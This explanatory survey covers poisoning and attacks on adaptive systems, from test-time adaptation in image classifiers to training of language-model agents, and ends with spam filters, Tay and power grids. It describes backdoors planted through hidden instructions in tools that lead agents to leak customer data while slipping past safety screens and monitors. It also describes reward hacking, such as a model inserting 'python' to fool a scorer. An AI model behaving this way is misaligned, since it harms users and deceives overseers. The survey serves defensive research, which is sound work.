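Adaptation can make a model less accurate even without an attacker. In a test on CIFAR-100-C in which the type of damage to the pictures kept changing, TENT ended with an error rate of 60.3%, compared with 46.2% for the unadapted model. One of the attacks in the comparison lowered TENT's error rate to 33.9%, so a filter that removed all the hostile pictures would have made the model worse.

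### Attacks on individual pictures

People soon notice when a model makes mistakes on most of its inputs. *Sample-Wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) studies an attacker who instead wants the model to misclassify only pictures that contain a chosen trigger, such as a patch on an object that other people photograph. The result resembles a backdoor, but the attacker never touches the original training data. The attack depends on hostile pictures being in the same batch as the picture with the trigger.

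This attacker also knows only the initial model and does not see other users' inputs. When half of each batch was hostile, the model gave the attacker's label to between 79% and 96% of the triggered pictures from CIFAR-10-C, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method. Without an attack, it gave that label to about 3%. The attack's success rate fell to about 60% when the hostile share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and to about 38% when the share was usually close to 10%.

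The model continued to predict each category about as often as usual, so a monitor that counted predictions would have had little to detect. Ignoring uncertain pictures did not help either, because the model was more confident about the hostile pictures than about ordinary ones. CoTTA's combination of protections reduced the attack's success rate to about 13%, but a modified attack raised it to about 41%. Nguyen and Nguyen measured stealth in only a few ways, and they acknowledge that other monitors, such as ones that track the network's internal values, might detect the attack.

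*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies test-time adaptation in federated learning, where hostile inputs on one device can affect the models on all the others.

### Replacing the mean with the median

When inputs arrive in a batch, the model can compare them. Fog over a city should affect most of the pictures in a batch, but an attacker usually controls only some of them. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) uses this difference by normalising with the median of the batch instead of the mean.

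In the earlier example, with nine values of 1 and one of 101, the mean is 11 and the median is 1. If a natural change moves all ten values to 3, both the mean and the median become 3. The median therefore reflects a change shared by all the values but is not affected by the single extreme value.

Wu and colleagues had proposed a different compromise, which mixes the batch's mean with the mean from training and gives the training mean a recommended weight of 0.6. If the training mean is 1, the mixture gives 5 under the attack in the example, which is better than the batch mean of 11 but still far from 1. For the natural change to 3, it gives 1.8, so the model follows only 40% of a real change. In this example, the median does better under both the attack and the natural change.

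Park and colleagues proved that a single hostile value can move the mean by any amount, while the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as fewer than half of all values are hostile. They tested the method against an attacker with full access who controlled 20% of each batch (10% for ImageNet-C). The model in these tests adapted only by recomputing its normalisation statistics.

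| Pictures | Statistic | Error with no attack | Error under a general attack | Success of a targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Mean | 14.9% | 31.0% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Median | 15.2% | 22.3% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Mean | 40.1% | 59.8% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Median | 40.8% | 48.6% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet-C | Mean | 66.6% | 81.5% | 97.8% |
| ImageNet-C | Median | 69.6% | 69.7% | 0.4% |

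The protection lowers accuracy somewhat when nobody attacks, because the median adapts a little less well to the damaged pictures. On CIFAR-10-C, it adds 0.3 points of error without an attack and removes 8.7 points under a general attack, so it is worth using if more than about 3% of batches are under attack. On ImageNet-C, it adds 2.9 points and removes 11.7, so the threshold is about 20%. A designer mainly worried about targeted attacks might use it even if attacks were much rarer, since the median stopped almost all targeted attacks on ImageNet-C.

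To preserve accuracy, Park and colleagues still calculate the spread by averaging squared distances, which leaves it vulnerable to extreme values. The value of 101 in the example would inflate the spread to about 32 and make the differences between ordinary pictures look tiny. Using a median for the spread as well gave stronger protection but substantially reduced accuracy.

Hostile values can also shift the median within the range of honest values. The median of 1 to 7 is 4, but adding four values of 100 moves it to 6. The effect grows with the number of hostile inputs. When Park and colleagues raised the share of hostile inputs on CIFAR-10-C from 20% to 40%, the success rate of the targeted attack rose from 19% to 38%.

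The median offers no protection once hostile values form a majority. If six hostile values are 101 and four benign values are 1, for example, the median is 101. Nguyen and Nguyen's attacker supplied half of each batch, just enough to fall outside Park and colleagues' guarantee. In that test, the median reduced the attack's success rate only to 72–84%.

The median also ignores a real change that affects a minority. Suppose three of ten users are in fog and their pictures give values of 5, while the other seven give 1. The mean rises to 2.2, but the median stays at 1, so the model doesn't adjust for the fog. As in the lower bound for hostile sources, three honest users in unusual conditions can look the same as three attackers. A service could put the foggy pictures in a separate batch, where the median would be 5 and the model would adapt to the fog. But an attacker would then need to add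 only four hostile pictures to the three honest ones to form a majority.

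## Experiments on training language-model agents

An image classifier that adapts during use learns from the pictures people send it, while an agent built on a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) learns from text and software, much of which outsiders produce. The agent reads a web page or a customer's message, takes an action such as clicking a link or searching a database, reads the result, and continues until it finishes the task.

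### Where the training environments come from

Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people in the industry for a newsletter by Epoch AI, a research group. Developers usually need software for the agent to use, a set of tasks, and a program that scores the agent's attempts. The software might be a copy of a spreadsheet application, and a task might be to make a table of revenue by region. The scoring program would compare the agent's table with a correct one.

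Agents learn from these in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates recorded demonstrations, which are often successful runs by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts each task several times and learns from the scores. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), gives each attempt an advantage:

(score − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

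If two of four attempts succeed, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes every word of the successful attempts more likely and every word of the failed ones less likely. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the agent learns nothing from the task.

Developers therefore want tasks of many difficulties, and harder ones as the agent improves. They also want tasks that cover many kinds of software, because customers use agents for work as varied as programming and expense reports. Other companies supply many of these tasks. Barber and Denain's sources put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and two of them said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports on one start-up that builds such environments. If a supplier sells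 the same environment to several developers, a flaw in it can affect all their agents.

Each part of the environment can change for innocent or hostile reasons:

| Part | Benign change | Malicious change |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The developer replaces tasks that have become too easy | A supplier adds tasks that teach a harmful habit |
| Tool output | A website changes its layout | A web page contains hidden instructions for agents |
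| Recorded demonstrations | A new model produces them in a different style | Some pair a trigger with a harmful action |
| Scoring program | A bug rejects correct answers in an unusual format | Someone makes it accept harmful answers |

### Poisoning the place where demonstrations are made

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested three points of entry for an attacker who wants to plant a backdoor:

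- **The demonstrations.** The attacker supplies recordings, some of which pair a trigger with a harmful action.
- **The starting model.** The attacker publishes a model that already has a backdoor, and a developer trains it further on clean data.
- **The environment.** The attacker controls a tool or web page that a stronger model, the teacher, uses while it records demonstrations. Hidden instructions there lead the teacher to take a harmful action, which the developer's own system then records.

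The third is environment poisoning. It resembles the attack by a malicious game partner, except that the attacker needs no access to the learner, its data or its training.

In the main test of this attack, the teacher model acted as a customer service agent for a simulated shop. It produced about 4,000 training examples, and in 200 of them (5%), hidden instructions in a compromised tool led it to send customer details to an outside server. A smaller student model then trained on all the examples. When the same hidden instructions later appeared in the student's tools, it leaked data every time, compared with 17% of the time before training.

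The student also improved at the test tasks, completing 43.8% of them, up from 22.6% before training. The same model completed 41.7% after training on clean data, so a developer who measured only completed tasks would have had no reason to suspect an attack.

In a second test, the teacher explored websites and produced about 54,000 examples, 2.3% of them poisoned. Before entering the training set, each recording had to pass through two other language models. One worked out what goal the recording served and the other judged whether it made sense, but neither checked for safety. Training raised the attack's success rate from 41% to 92%.

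Boisvert and colleagues then screened the examples with four models designed to detect unsafe content:

| Screening model | Websites: poisoned examples caught | Websites: clean examples flagged | Service desk: poisoned examples caught | Service desk: clean examples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AprielGuard | 69.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 6.6% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 50.3% |
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
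| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |

GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged half of the clean service-desk examples because they contained addresses and card numbers, which a service desk has to handle. It would still have missed 158 of the 200 poisoned examples. When the researchers put poisoned demonstrations directly into the service-desk data, 100 gave the attack a 97% success rate, 80 gave it 1%, and 40 had no effect. An imperfect screen may therefore be enough. If those figures carry over to the poisoned tool, a screen that caught 60% of the 200 examples would have almost stopped the attack, although the attacker could respond by poisoning more.

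Monitoring the trained student did little to stop the attack. Two programs checked what the student read and did, and were supposed to stop a task if they found anything malicious. At the service desk, the attack still succeeded every time. On websites, it succeeded 85% of the time with one program and 93% with the other. Boisvert and colleagues argue that such programs fail because they judge each step separately. Sending a customer's address to a delivery company may be part of the job, so a monitor needs the customer's request to judge that step.

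Further training on clean data didn't remove backdoors either. When the starting model had a backdoor, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in the service-desk setting after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. In another test, GRPO on clean tasks raised the share of tasks completed from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack's success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared during this training, and the score depended only on whether the agent completed the task, so training did nothing to discourage the harmful response.

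One defence looked for unusual patterns in the changes to the model's weights. It detected every attack but also flagged 97% of harmless service-desk tasks and all harmless website tasks. The researchers had set its baseline for normal changes using examples from somewhat different tasks, so it treated these legitimate tasks as anomalies.

The attack is easiest to hide when the harmful action doesn't interfere with the task. When the trigger sent the agent to another website, the attack worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks. A developer would notice this if the trigger appeared in a test. The environment-poisoning tests used the hidden instructions themselves as the trigger. Training made the student much more likely to obey those instructions, but the tests don't show that a harmless-looking phrase would have had the same effect.

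### Checking answers from other learners

Several computers can share the work of reinforcement learning by exchanging the answers their models write. Each computer scores all the answers and updates its own model. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied what happens when one participant is malicious.

GRPO is vulnerable to malicious participants because it gives a whole answer a single advantage. If one sends a correct solution that also contains an irrelevant sentence, the scoring program gives it full marks, and the other models learn the sentence along with the mathematics. When one participant in four was malicious, nearly all the honest models' answers contained the planted sentence within about 40 rounds of training. Other attacks taught the models a false sum, added an untrusted software library to their programs, or made their answers more than twice as long.

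The first defence checks whether the common model could plausibly have produced an incoming answer. All participants start each round with the same model, so each can run the answer through its own copy. In these experiments, honest participants always chose the next word (or part of a word) from the model's 50 most likely options, so the defence rejects any answer that contains a less likely choice. This stopped the irrelevant sentence and the untrusted library, and it should reject almost no honest answers.

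The check failed against the false sum, because a wrong digit can easily be among the 50 most likely options. It also failed against long answers, because the attacker had obtained them from the common model. The check is unsuitable when participants use different models, even though that difference is benign, because an answer that is unlikely under one model may be normal for another.

The second defence uses a separate language model to judge each answer, and gives a score of zero to any answer the judge classifies as malicious. This defence doesn't require participants to share a model. The table shows how many answers each judge accepted. The number in each judge's name is its size in billions of parameters.

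| Judge | Answers with the false sum | Answers with the irrelevant sentence | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-14B, explains its reasoning first | 1.5% | 3.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen-14B, gives only a verdict | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| Qwen-7B, explains its reasoning first | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| Qwen-32B, explains its reasoning first | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The first judge blocked more than 96% of the poisoned answers in both tests, but also rejected about a quarter of the good ones. The largest judge rejected only 4% of good answers but often missed the irrelevant sentence, perhaps because it focused on the mathematics. During training, the first judge prevented the attacks with the sentence and the library, but did not stop the long answers. The false sum spread until about the fiftieth round, and then the models unlearned it.

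Blagoev and colleagues measured the judge's false alarms but not their effect on learning. Under GRPO, a false alarm can teach the model to avoid a correct answer. For example, if all four answers to a question are correct and the judge rejects one, the scores become 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the rejected answer has an advantage of −1.73. If only 1% of answers were malicious, about 96% of this judge's rejections would be mistakes.

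Two defences that need fewer resources also have problems. Discarding answers with unusual scores would hurt learning early on, when correct answers are unusual and the model most needs them. Letting the model in training act as its own judge failed. The model received no reward for rejecting bad contributions and ended up accepting everything. None of the attackers in the study tried to deceive the judge, so the blocking rates may be lower against attackers who do.

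### Scoring programs that make mistakes

A scoring program can mislead a learner even when there is no attacker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of scoring errors in reinforcement learning for language models. Programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers, for example because the model wrote "0.5" instead of "1/2". Language models that act as judges more often accept wrong answers.

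If the errors are random, their effect depends on

J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of correct answers rejected)

J is the average difference in score between a correct answer and a wrong one. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so J was about 0.90. A language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so J was about 0.50. Theory predicts that a learner still improves if J is positive, but more slowly.

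Some models tolerate a lot of random error. When researchers reversed the scores on 40% of questions (J = 0.2), one model's accuracy rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when every score was correct. Another model collapsed when they reversed only 30%, so J alone does not predict the outcome.

Errors that the model can trigger are more dangerous than errors it can't. In one experiment, the scoring program accepted any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to include the word in its answers, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct program. When a similar error occurred only half the time, the model did not exploit it. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error initially occurs.

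During training, an agent can find answers that exploit a faulty scoring program without an attacker's help. It tries many answers, and training reinforces whichever ones score well, so an accidental bug can do as much damage as a deliberate one. Barber and Denain's sources consistently named such exploitation, known as reward hacking, as a top concern when they assess an environment. A developer who finds such a bug should fix it whether or not someone planted it.

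Demonstrations that include cheating can lead a model to cheat in later training. In one reviewed study, six models first learned from recordings, only 1.2% of which included cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of later reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Among eight models that had not seen the recordings, two also learned to cheat, but their real performance stopped improving rather than collapsing. A teacher that occasionally cheats can therefore give a developer a result much like poisoning.

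In one study of agents that use tools, more secure scoring programs reduced cheating from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the share of tasks the agents completed. But the study tested agents only after training, and Gupta and Joshi found no studies of how scoring errors affect agents while they train on long tasks with tools. They also found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error. A correction for random mistakes, for instance, may do nothing about an error that the learner can trigger.

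### When clean data strengthens the poison

A developer who suspects a batch of data might train a small model on it to see what the model learns, or mix the batch with clean data to dilute any poison. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which testing on a small model misses the poison and adding clean data makes it stronger.

In their main experiment, they told a language model always to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name. The lists contained no German words. They then trained a second copy of the model on these lists, and it never answered in German. Next, the researchers added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt included the chosen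 name, and never otherwise. Training on the first 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect, so longer training does not explain the result.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern with more harmful behaviour and with pictures:

| Experiment | Behaviour with the trigger, poisoned data only | Behaviour with the trigger, after adding similar clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists | 0% of answers in German | 72.0% |
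| Examples of cheating on tasks | 6.7% of answers misaligned (harmful or hostile to people) | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits with a white patch | 9.8% of other digits misread as 7 | 60.5% |

In the cheating experiment, the trigger was an instruction only to satisfy the scoring program. Under an ordinary instruction, the model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, about as often as before training, so an ordinary safety test would have missed the change.

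The proposed explanation is that clean data helps the model learn which feature to link with German. In the poisoned lists, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, and the model mostly links German with the task, which is more prominent. Ordinary conversation doesn't include that task, so no German appears. The clean lists contain the same task without the German influence, which makes the name the better predictor.

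Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. The share of the behaviour that appears when an ordinary prompt contains the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + qN))

where P is the number of poisoned examples, N is the number of clean ones, and q is how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger. With P = 5,000 and the paper's illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 without clean data. Adding 100,000 closely matched examples raises it to 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

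When the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. Similarly, adding correctly labelled digits of other kinds in the digit experiment lowered the error rate from 9.8% to 6.2%. However, one general-purpose data set raised misalignment in the cheating experiment to 9.7%, so developers cannot assume that loosely related data is harmless.

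These results come from two small language models and a small image classifier, and diluting poisoned data with clean data doesn't always strengthen the poison. One of the language models learned the backdoor without any clean data when there were enough poisoned examples, and no amount of clean data produced the backdoor when there were very few. But the results show that inspecting a batch on its own can give false reassurance. Training data can also pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned, as *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed.

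The dilution result also suggests that variety is a limited defence. Variety helped Xu's agents recover because it taught them to adjust to the conditions they met. Differences between training examples can likewise teach a language model to misbehave only when it sees a trigger. A developer who adds thousands of varied, clean examples may make a backdoor more precise, unless some of them include the trigger and show normal behaviour. According to the regression model, those examples should weaken the backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can include it only by luck.

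Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that reveal where an example came from, such as distinctive templates, before mixing data from several sources. They have not tested this as a defence, but removing the names from all the number lists eliminated the German answers in all nine versions they tried. Developers could still keep a separate record of each example's source for their own checks. Deciding what to remove is difficult because a label such as "icy road" may also be what lets a model learn the right behaviour for each surface.

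## Evidence from systems in use

In the experiments so far, researchers knew which changes were attacks because they had made the changes themselves. Operators of working systems have to find out afterwards, often from incomplete records. Attackers feed false data to systems that learn, but operators have also blocked harmless changes that looked like attacks.

### Microsoft's Tay chatbot

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental chatbot that imitated the casual speech of young adults. According to CNN (2016), Tay was one central program that anyone could talk to on Twitter and two other services, and it picked up new language as people talked to it. Within a day it was praising Hitler and abusing feminists. Microsoft took it offline after less than 16 hours, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025), a University of Texas case study.

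In Microsoft's explanation, quoted in The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016), vice-president Peter Lee blamed Tay's offensive tweets on a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. Some users told Tay to "repeat after me", and it posted whatever they wrote next. Others led it to agree with hateful statements. In one of Ethics Unwrapped's examples, a user tentatively suggested that Jews were behind the September 11 attacks, and Tay soon stated this as fact.

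It is less clear how much Tay learned from this. A program that repeats a sentence on command doesn't need to learn anything, and one that agrees with a user may only be reacting to the current conversation. Poisoning would require a lasting change that affected Tay's replies to other people. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes such a change. It says Tay used its conversations as training data, the repeated messages skewed that data, and Tay then produced offensive language unprompted when talking to innocent users. The Hacker News also reported that some of the offensive replies were not repetitions, but added that Microsoft had not disclosed the exact flaw.

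Microsoft could have determined whether learning caused Tay's offensive answers by asking two saved copies, one from launch and one from shutdown, the same neutral questions without showing either copy any earlier conversation. If only the later copy had given offensive answers, learning would have been the cause.

The attack was hard to filter out because Tay was designed to pick up phrases from strangers. A sudden run of similar messages could also have had a harmless cause, such as a football final. Lee called the attack "coordinated", but a filter that checks one message at a time cannot detect coordination between senders.

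### False reports to filters

Telling malicious changes to training data from benign ones is a daily difficulty in spam filtering. *Collaborative spam filtering with the hashing trick* (Attenberg, Weinberger and colleagues, 2009) explains that services such as Yahoo Mail and Gmail train their filters on users' reports of what is and isn't spam. Honest users disagree substantially about this, so a report that contradicts the filter is not suspicious in itself.

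Spammers take advantage of that. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, describes Google's experience with groups that report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam" to shift the boundary that Gmail's filter learns. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein recommends three defences, none of which requires a verdict on any single report:

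- Limit how much of the training data can come from a small group of users or internet addresses.
- Run the new filter beside the old one on the same mail, and measure how far their decisions differ.
- Keep a "golden" set of curated attacks and normal messages, and release the new filter only if it classifies them accurately.

Suppose 10,000 honest users each send one report and 20 hostile accounts send 1,000 each. The hostile reports make up two thirds of the data. If the service counts at most five reports per account, they make up about 1%. The limit hardly affects honest users, since most people supply very little data, as Attenberg and colleagues note. To supply half of the data under this limit, the attackers would need 2,000 accounts, which they can buy. Bursztein blames the industry's widespread use of rate limits for much of the black market in accounts and internet addresses.

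The golden set measures harm directly, because a filter that has become worse at catching known spam fails the test whether spammers or confused users caused the decline. But the set has to keep up with real changes in email, or it will block a filter that has correctly adapted. Bursztein doesn't report how often the defences stopped an attack or blocked a good update, so this account is stronger evidence that poisoning happens than that the defences work.

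Attackers also use feedback against other people. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to push down the CNN app in two app stores. Bursztein warns against assuming that whoever benefits from false feedback is responsible for it, because attackers have bought fake likes for innocent people's content to cover their tracks or get those people punished.

A file's history can reveal an attack even when its contents do not. VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, received many variants of one piece of ransomware, which is malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Some of the variants wouldn't run but still counted as members of the same family. AVID (2023), a database of AI failures, classes the incident as poisoning of incoming data. Researchers noticed that every sample had the same compile time, and found that someone had used a tool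 to generate the variants from one original. A more careful attacker could have changed the compile times.

### A surge of searches that looked like an attack

On 25 June 2009, as reports spread that Michael Jackson had gone to hospital, millions of people searched for news about him at once. Krazit's *Google Thought Jackson Traffic Was Attack* reports that Google News showed some of them an error page saying their queries resembled automated requests from a virus or spyware. Google later admitted that it had mistaken the surge for an automated attack. The problem lasted about 25 minutes, according to NDTV's *Google mistakes Jackson queries for attack* (2009).

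The surge was sudden, enormous and repetitive, as an automated attack would be. It differed from an attack in its cause, which was reported in the news stories that people were trying to reach. Rejecting unusual traffic does the most harm when something unusual has really happened, so the mistake came at the worst time. Google News was protecting a service, not selecting training data, but a recommender that discarded the same surge would have failed to learn what its readers wanted.

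### Faults and attacks in power systems

Engineers who run power grids and factories have a practical reason to ask whether a problem is accidental or malicious, because replacing a faulty part does not remove an intruder. *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks* (Roy and Dey, 2023) sets out when measurements alone can distinguish faults from attacks.

They describe a machine by the equation

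rate of change of x = Ax + Bu + η

where x is the machine's state, such as its temperatures and pressures, and u is the set of commands to its controls. The matrices A and B describe how the machine behaves by itself and how it responds to commands. The term η is an unexplained disturbance. If an attacker adds false commands α, then η = Bα. If a part fails, then η = Ef, where f is the severity of the fault and E describes its effects, which engineers know from earlier analysis of possible failures.

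A program estimates η by running a model of the machine beside the real one and finding the correction that keeps them together. It then calculates

M = (distance from η to the nearest possible attack) − (distance from η to the nearest possible fault)

A negative M indicates an attack and a positive M a fault. If M is zero, the measurements cannot separate them.

In Roy and Dey's simulations, an attack's false commands push the two parts of the state in the ratio 3 to 2, and the fault pushes them in the ratio 2 to 5. A disturbance of (6, 4) fits an attack exactly and is about 4.1 away from the nearest fault, so M is −4.1. A disturbance of (4, 10) fits a fault exactly and is about 6.1 away from the nearest attack, so M is +6.1.

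The method works here because the attacker has only one control to misuse. With a second, independent control, the attacker could push the state in any direction and copy every fault exactly. Roy and Dey call such attacks fault-mimicking. These attacks are another case of two worlds that produce the same data. Their formula finds the attack closest to a chosen fault. That attack is an exact copy only if the attacker's controls can produce the fault's effects, so a machine with more controls gives an attacker more ways to imitate a fault.

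The method requires engineers to measure the whole state and know A, B and E. It also assumes that the attacker does not tamper with the sensors and that a fault and an attack do not happen at the same time. Roy and Dey tested it in only two simulations, one of a fault and one of an attack. It classified both correctly once its estimates had settled, but M was not yet positive for the first 0.2 seconds of the fault.

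### Comparing several records of one measurement

An attack over a network can leave traces that a broken part would not. In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis of Cyberspace Logs*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use such traces to investigate failures in systems that coordinate solar panels, household batteries and electric cars. Faults in these systems can go unnoticed. In weak sunlight, for example, a short circuit between solar panels may not produce enough current to melt a fuse.

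The investigation starts from an incident report that names an abnormal measurement:

1. A program finds the variables in the control software that hold this measurement. It traces them back to where the data came in and forward to the commands that the software sends out.
2. It removes unimportant steps from the resulting map. In the first test, this reduced the map from 57 steps to 41.
3. An analyst uses the recorded sequence of events to pick out the paths that matter.
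4. The program compares the measurement as the device recorded it, as it crossed the network and as the software logged it. It also checks whether the value is unusual by past standards, and whether each later step in the software follows from the one before.
5. The analyst weighs the results and names the likely cause.

Ahsan and colleagues applied the method to public control software and to five incidents they had constructed to resemble real ones. The values in the table are for one measurement from a piece of equipment.

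| Real cause of the failure | Value at the device | Value on the network and in the software's log | Later steps in the software | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 1,972,302 (unusual) | Same | Consistent | Fault |
| False data on the network | 1,156,740 | 1,430,308 | Consistent | False data |
| Tampering with the software's memory | Normal | Same | One value changes without cause | Memory tampering |
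| Tampering with the software's memory | 1,243,590 (slightly unusual) | Same | One value changes without cause | Memory tampering |
| Fault, with an attacker also altering the data | 1,972,302 (unusual) | 1,896,739 | Consistent | False data (wrong) |

Ahsan and colleagues designed the last incident to mislead the method. An attacker was present but had not caused the failure. An operator who trusted the method's conclusion would look for an intruder and leave the faulty equipment in place. Five constructed cases cannot provide an accuracy rate, and the paper does not give one. The method also needs complete logs, a record of normal values and an experienced analyst.

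The method's rules leave a more serious gap for training environments. If someone sabotages a solar panel by hand, the device, the network and the software all record the same unusual value, so the method indicates a fault rather than an attack. Environment poisoning often produces matching records in the same way. For example, when a saboteur ices a test track, the car's sensors measure the ice correctly and every record agrees.

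### Testing a sensor with random silences

The methods above use whatever evidence arrives, but a system can also act and check the response. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, a method that does this to protect active sensors such as radar, which send out a signal and measure what comes back.

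One example is the wheel-speed sensor in a car's antilock brakes. The sensor produces a magnetic field next to a toothed metal ring that turns with the wheel. Each passing tooth disturbs the field, so the frequency of the sensor's signal gives the wheel's speed. An attacker can add a false signal by placing a coil nearby. In a simulation by Shoukry and colleagues, this made a car skid off the road as it braked on ice.

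PyCRA switches off the sensor's field for a few milliseconds at random moments. The ring has no power source and can only respond to the field it receives, so its signal must die away. If a signal continues, something else is producing it. An attacker who detects the shutoff can switch off the false signal too, but only after the shutoff has begun, because its timing is random. The attacker's coil then needs time to lose its field, and more computing power can't remove that delay.

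The sensor's own field also takes time to fade, which could hide the attacker's delay. PyCRA therefore uses a model of the sensor to predict the fading signal and subtracts the prediction from the measurement. Suppose one millisecond into a silence the model predicts 4.0 volts and the sensor reads 4.6. The extra 0.6 volts may come from an attacker. PyCRA averages the squares of these differences over the silence and raises an alarm if the average is larger than ordinary noise would produce. PyCRA detected the attack in one test even though the false signal disappeared in 2 milliseconds and the sensor's own signal took 35.

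Shoukry and colleagues ran more than 30 detection experiments with a ring from a Mazda sports car. When the sensor took 10,000 readings per second, PyCRA reliably detected attackers who needed at least 500 to 700 microseconds to go silent. At 30,000 readings per second, that minimum fell to 100 to 200 microseconds. Coils then on sale that were strong enough for the attack took much longer to go silent. In further experiments, PyCRA identified the attacker's frequencies, usually within 10 to 15 milliseconds, so the sensor could keep reporting the true speed.

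The attacker also has to decide when to start again. If the false signal returns while the sensor is still silent, it exposes the attack. If the chance of this mistake is α in each test, the chance of exposure over K tests is at least

1 − (1 − α)ᴷ

With α at 1%, this reaches 95% after 300 tests. PyCRA makes the decision harder by bringing the field back weakly at first, so that background noise partly hides its return. When the field is at a third of its normal strength, the attacker has to listen nine times as long to keep the same risk of a mistake.

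PyCRA cannot test a thermometer or an ordinary camera, because neither sends out a signal. It can miss an attacker whose equipment goes silent faster than the sensor can measure. Temperature and ageing can also make the sensor's model less accurate, which makes an attack easier to hide.

Finally, Shoukry and colleagues assume that nobody has tampered with the measured object. If someone replaced the toothed ring with one with a different number of teeth, the sensor would report the wrong speed, but the ring's signal would still stop whenever the sensor stopped probing it. PyCRA can show that a signal comes from a real object but not that the object is as it should be, so an iced track would pass this kind of test because the ice is real.

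### What designers can use in a training environment

A simulated environment has no coil that takes time to fade, so a forged response need not lag. Random timing could still be useful. Suppose a tampered simulator makes the road slippery in 1% of episodes. By the same formula, 300 braking tests at random moments would have a 95% chance of encountering the slippery road. Tests on a fixed schedule might never encounter it if the attacker knew the schedule. Neither kind of test would find a backdoor whose trigger it did not include.

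Designers can use a close equivalent of Gmail's golden set and its comparison of old and new filters. They can keep a trusted reference run, in which a fixed policy performs the same manoeuvres after every update to the environment, and compare the results with stored ones. Differences show that the environment has changed but not why, so designers would also need a log of who changed what and when.

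Change logs and measurements of the environment's behaviour are most useful together. Suppose the log shows that an engineer lowered the friction coefficient from 0.7 to 0.5. A car braking from 50 kilometres an hour should then stop in about 20 metres instead of 14. If it needs 98 metres, the log is wrong or incomplete. Like Roy and Dey's method, this check compares a change with the effects that a known cause could produce. It cannot expose someone who makes a harmful change and records it accurately as an ordinary adjustment.

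Designers can also sign each approved version of an environment with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that stops matching if anyone alters the file afterwards. But a signature does not protect against harmful changes made before the signing. In a case from MITRE's catalogue, an outsider obtained an access token with excessive permissions and used it to add malicious instructions to the source code of the Amazon Q coding assistant. Amazon's release process then automatically included the instructions in an official version, and a signature on that version would have been valid.

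Provenance, the record of where something came from and who altered it, is therefore evidence about intent but not proof. Suppose designers have a history of 1,000 changes, 20 of them malicious:

| Source of the change | Malicious | Benign | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised account | 5 | 945 | 0.5% |
| No authorisation | 15 | 35 | 30% |

The five malicious changes in the first row came through stolen accounts. The 35 benign changes in the second row might be quick repairs by engineers who skipped the approval process. In the first section, adapting to an attack has a loss of 90 and ignoring a useful change has a loss of 10. With those values, adapting to every change would bring a total loss of 1,800. Adapting only to authorised changes would bring a loss of 800, with 450 from the stolen accounts and 350 from the ignored repairs.

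That advantage disappears if attackers learn the rule. If all 20 malicious changes came through stolen accounts, adapting only to authorised changes would lead to a loss of 2,150, which is higher than the loss from ignoring the log. Designers can reduce both kinds of loss by putting authorised changes through the reference run as well and holding unauthorised ones for review instead of discarding them.
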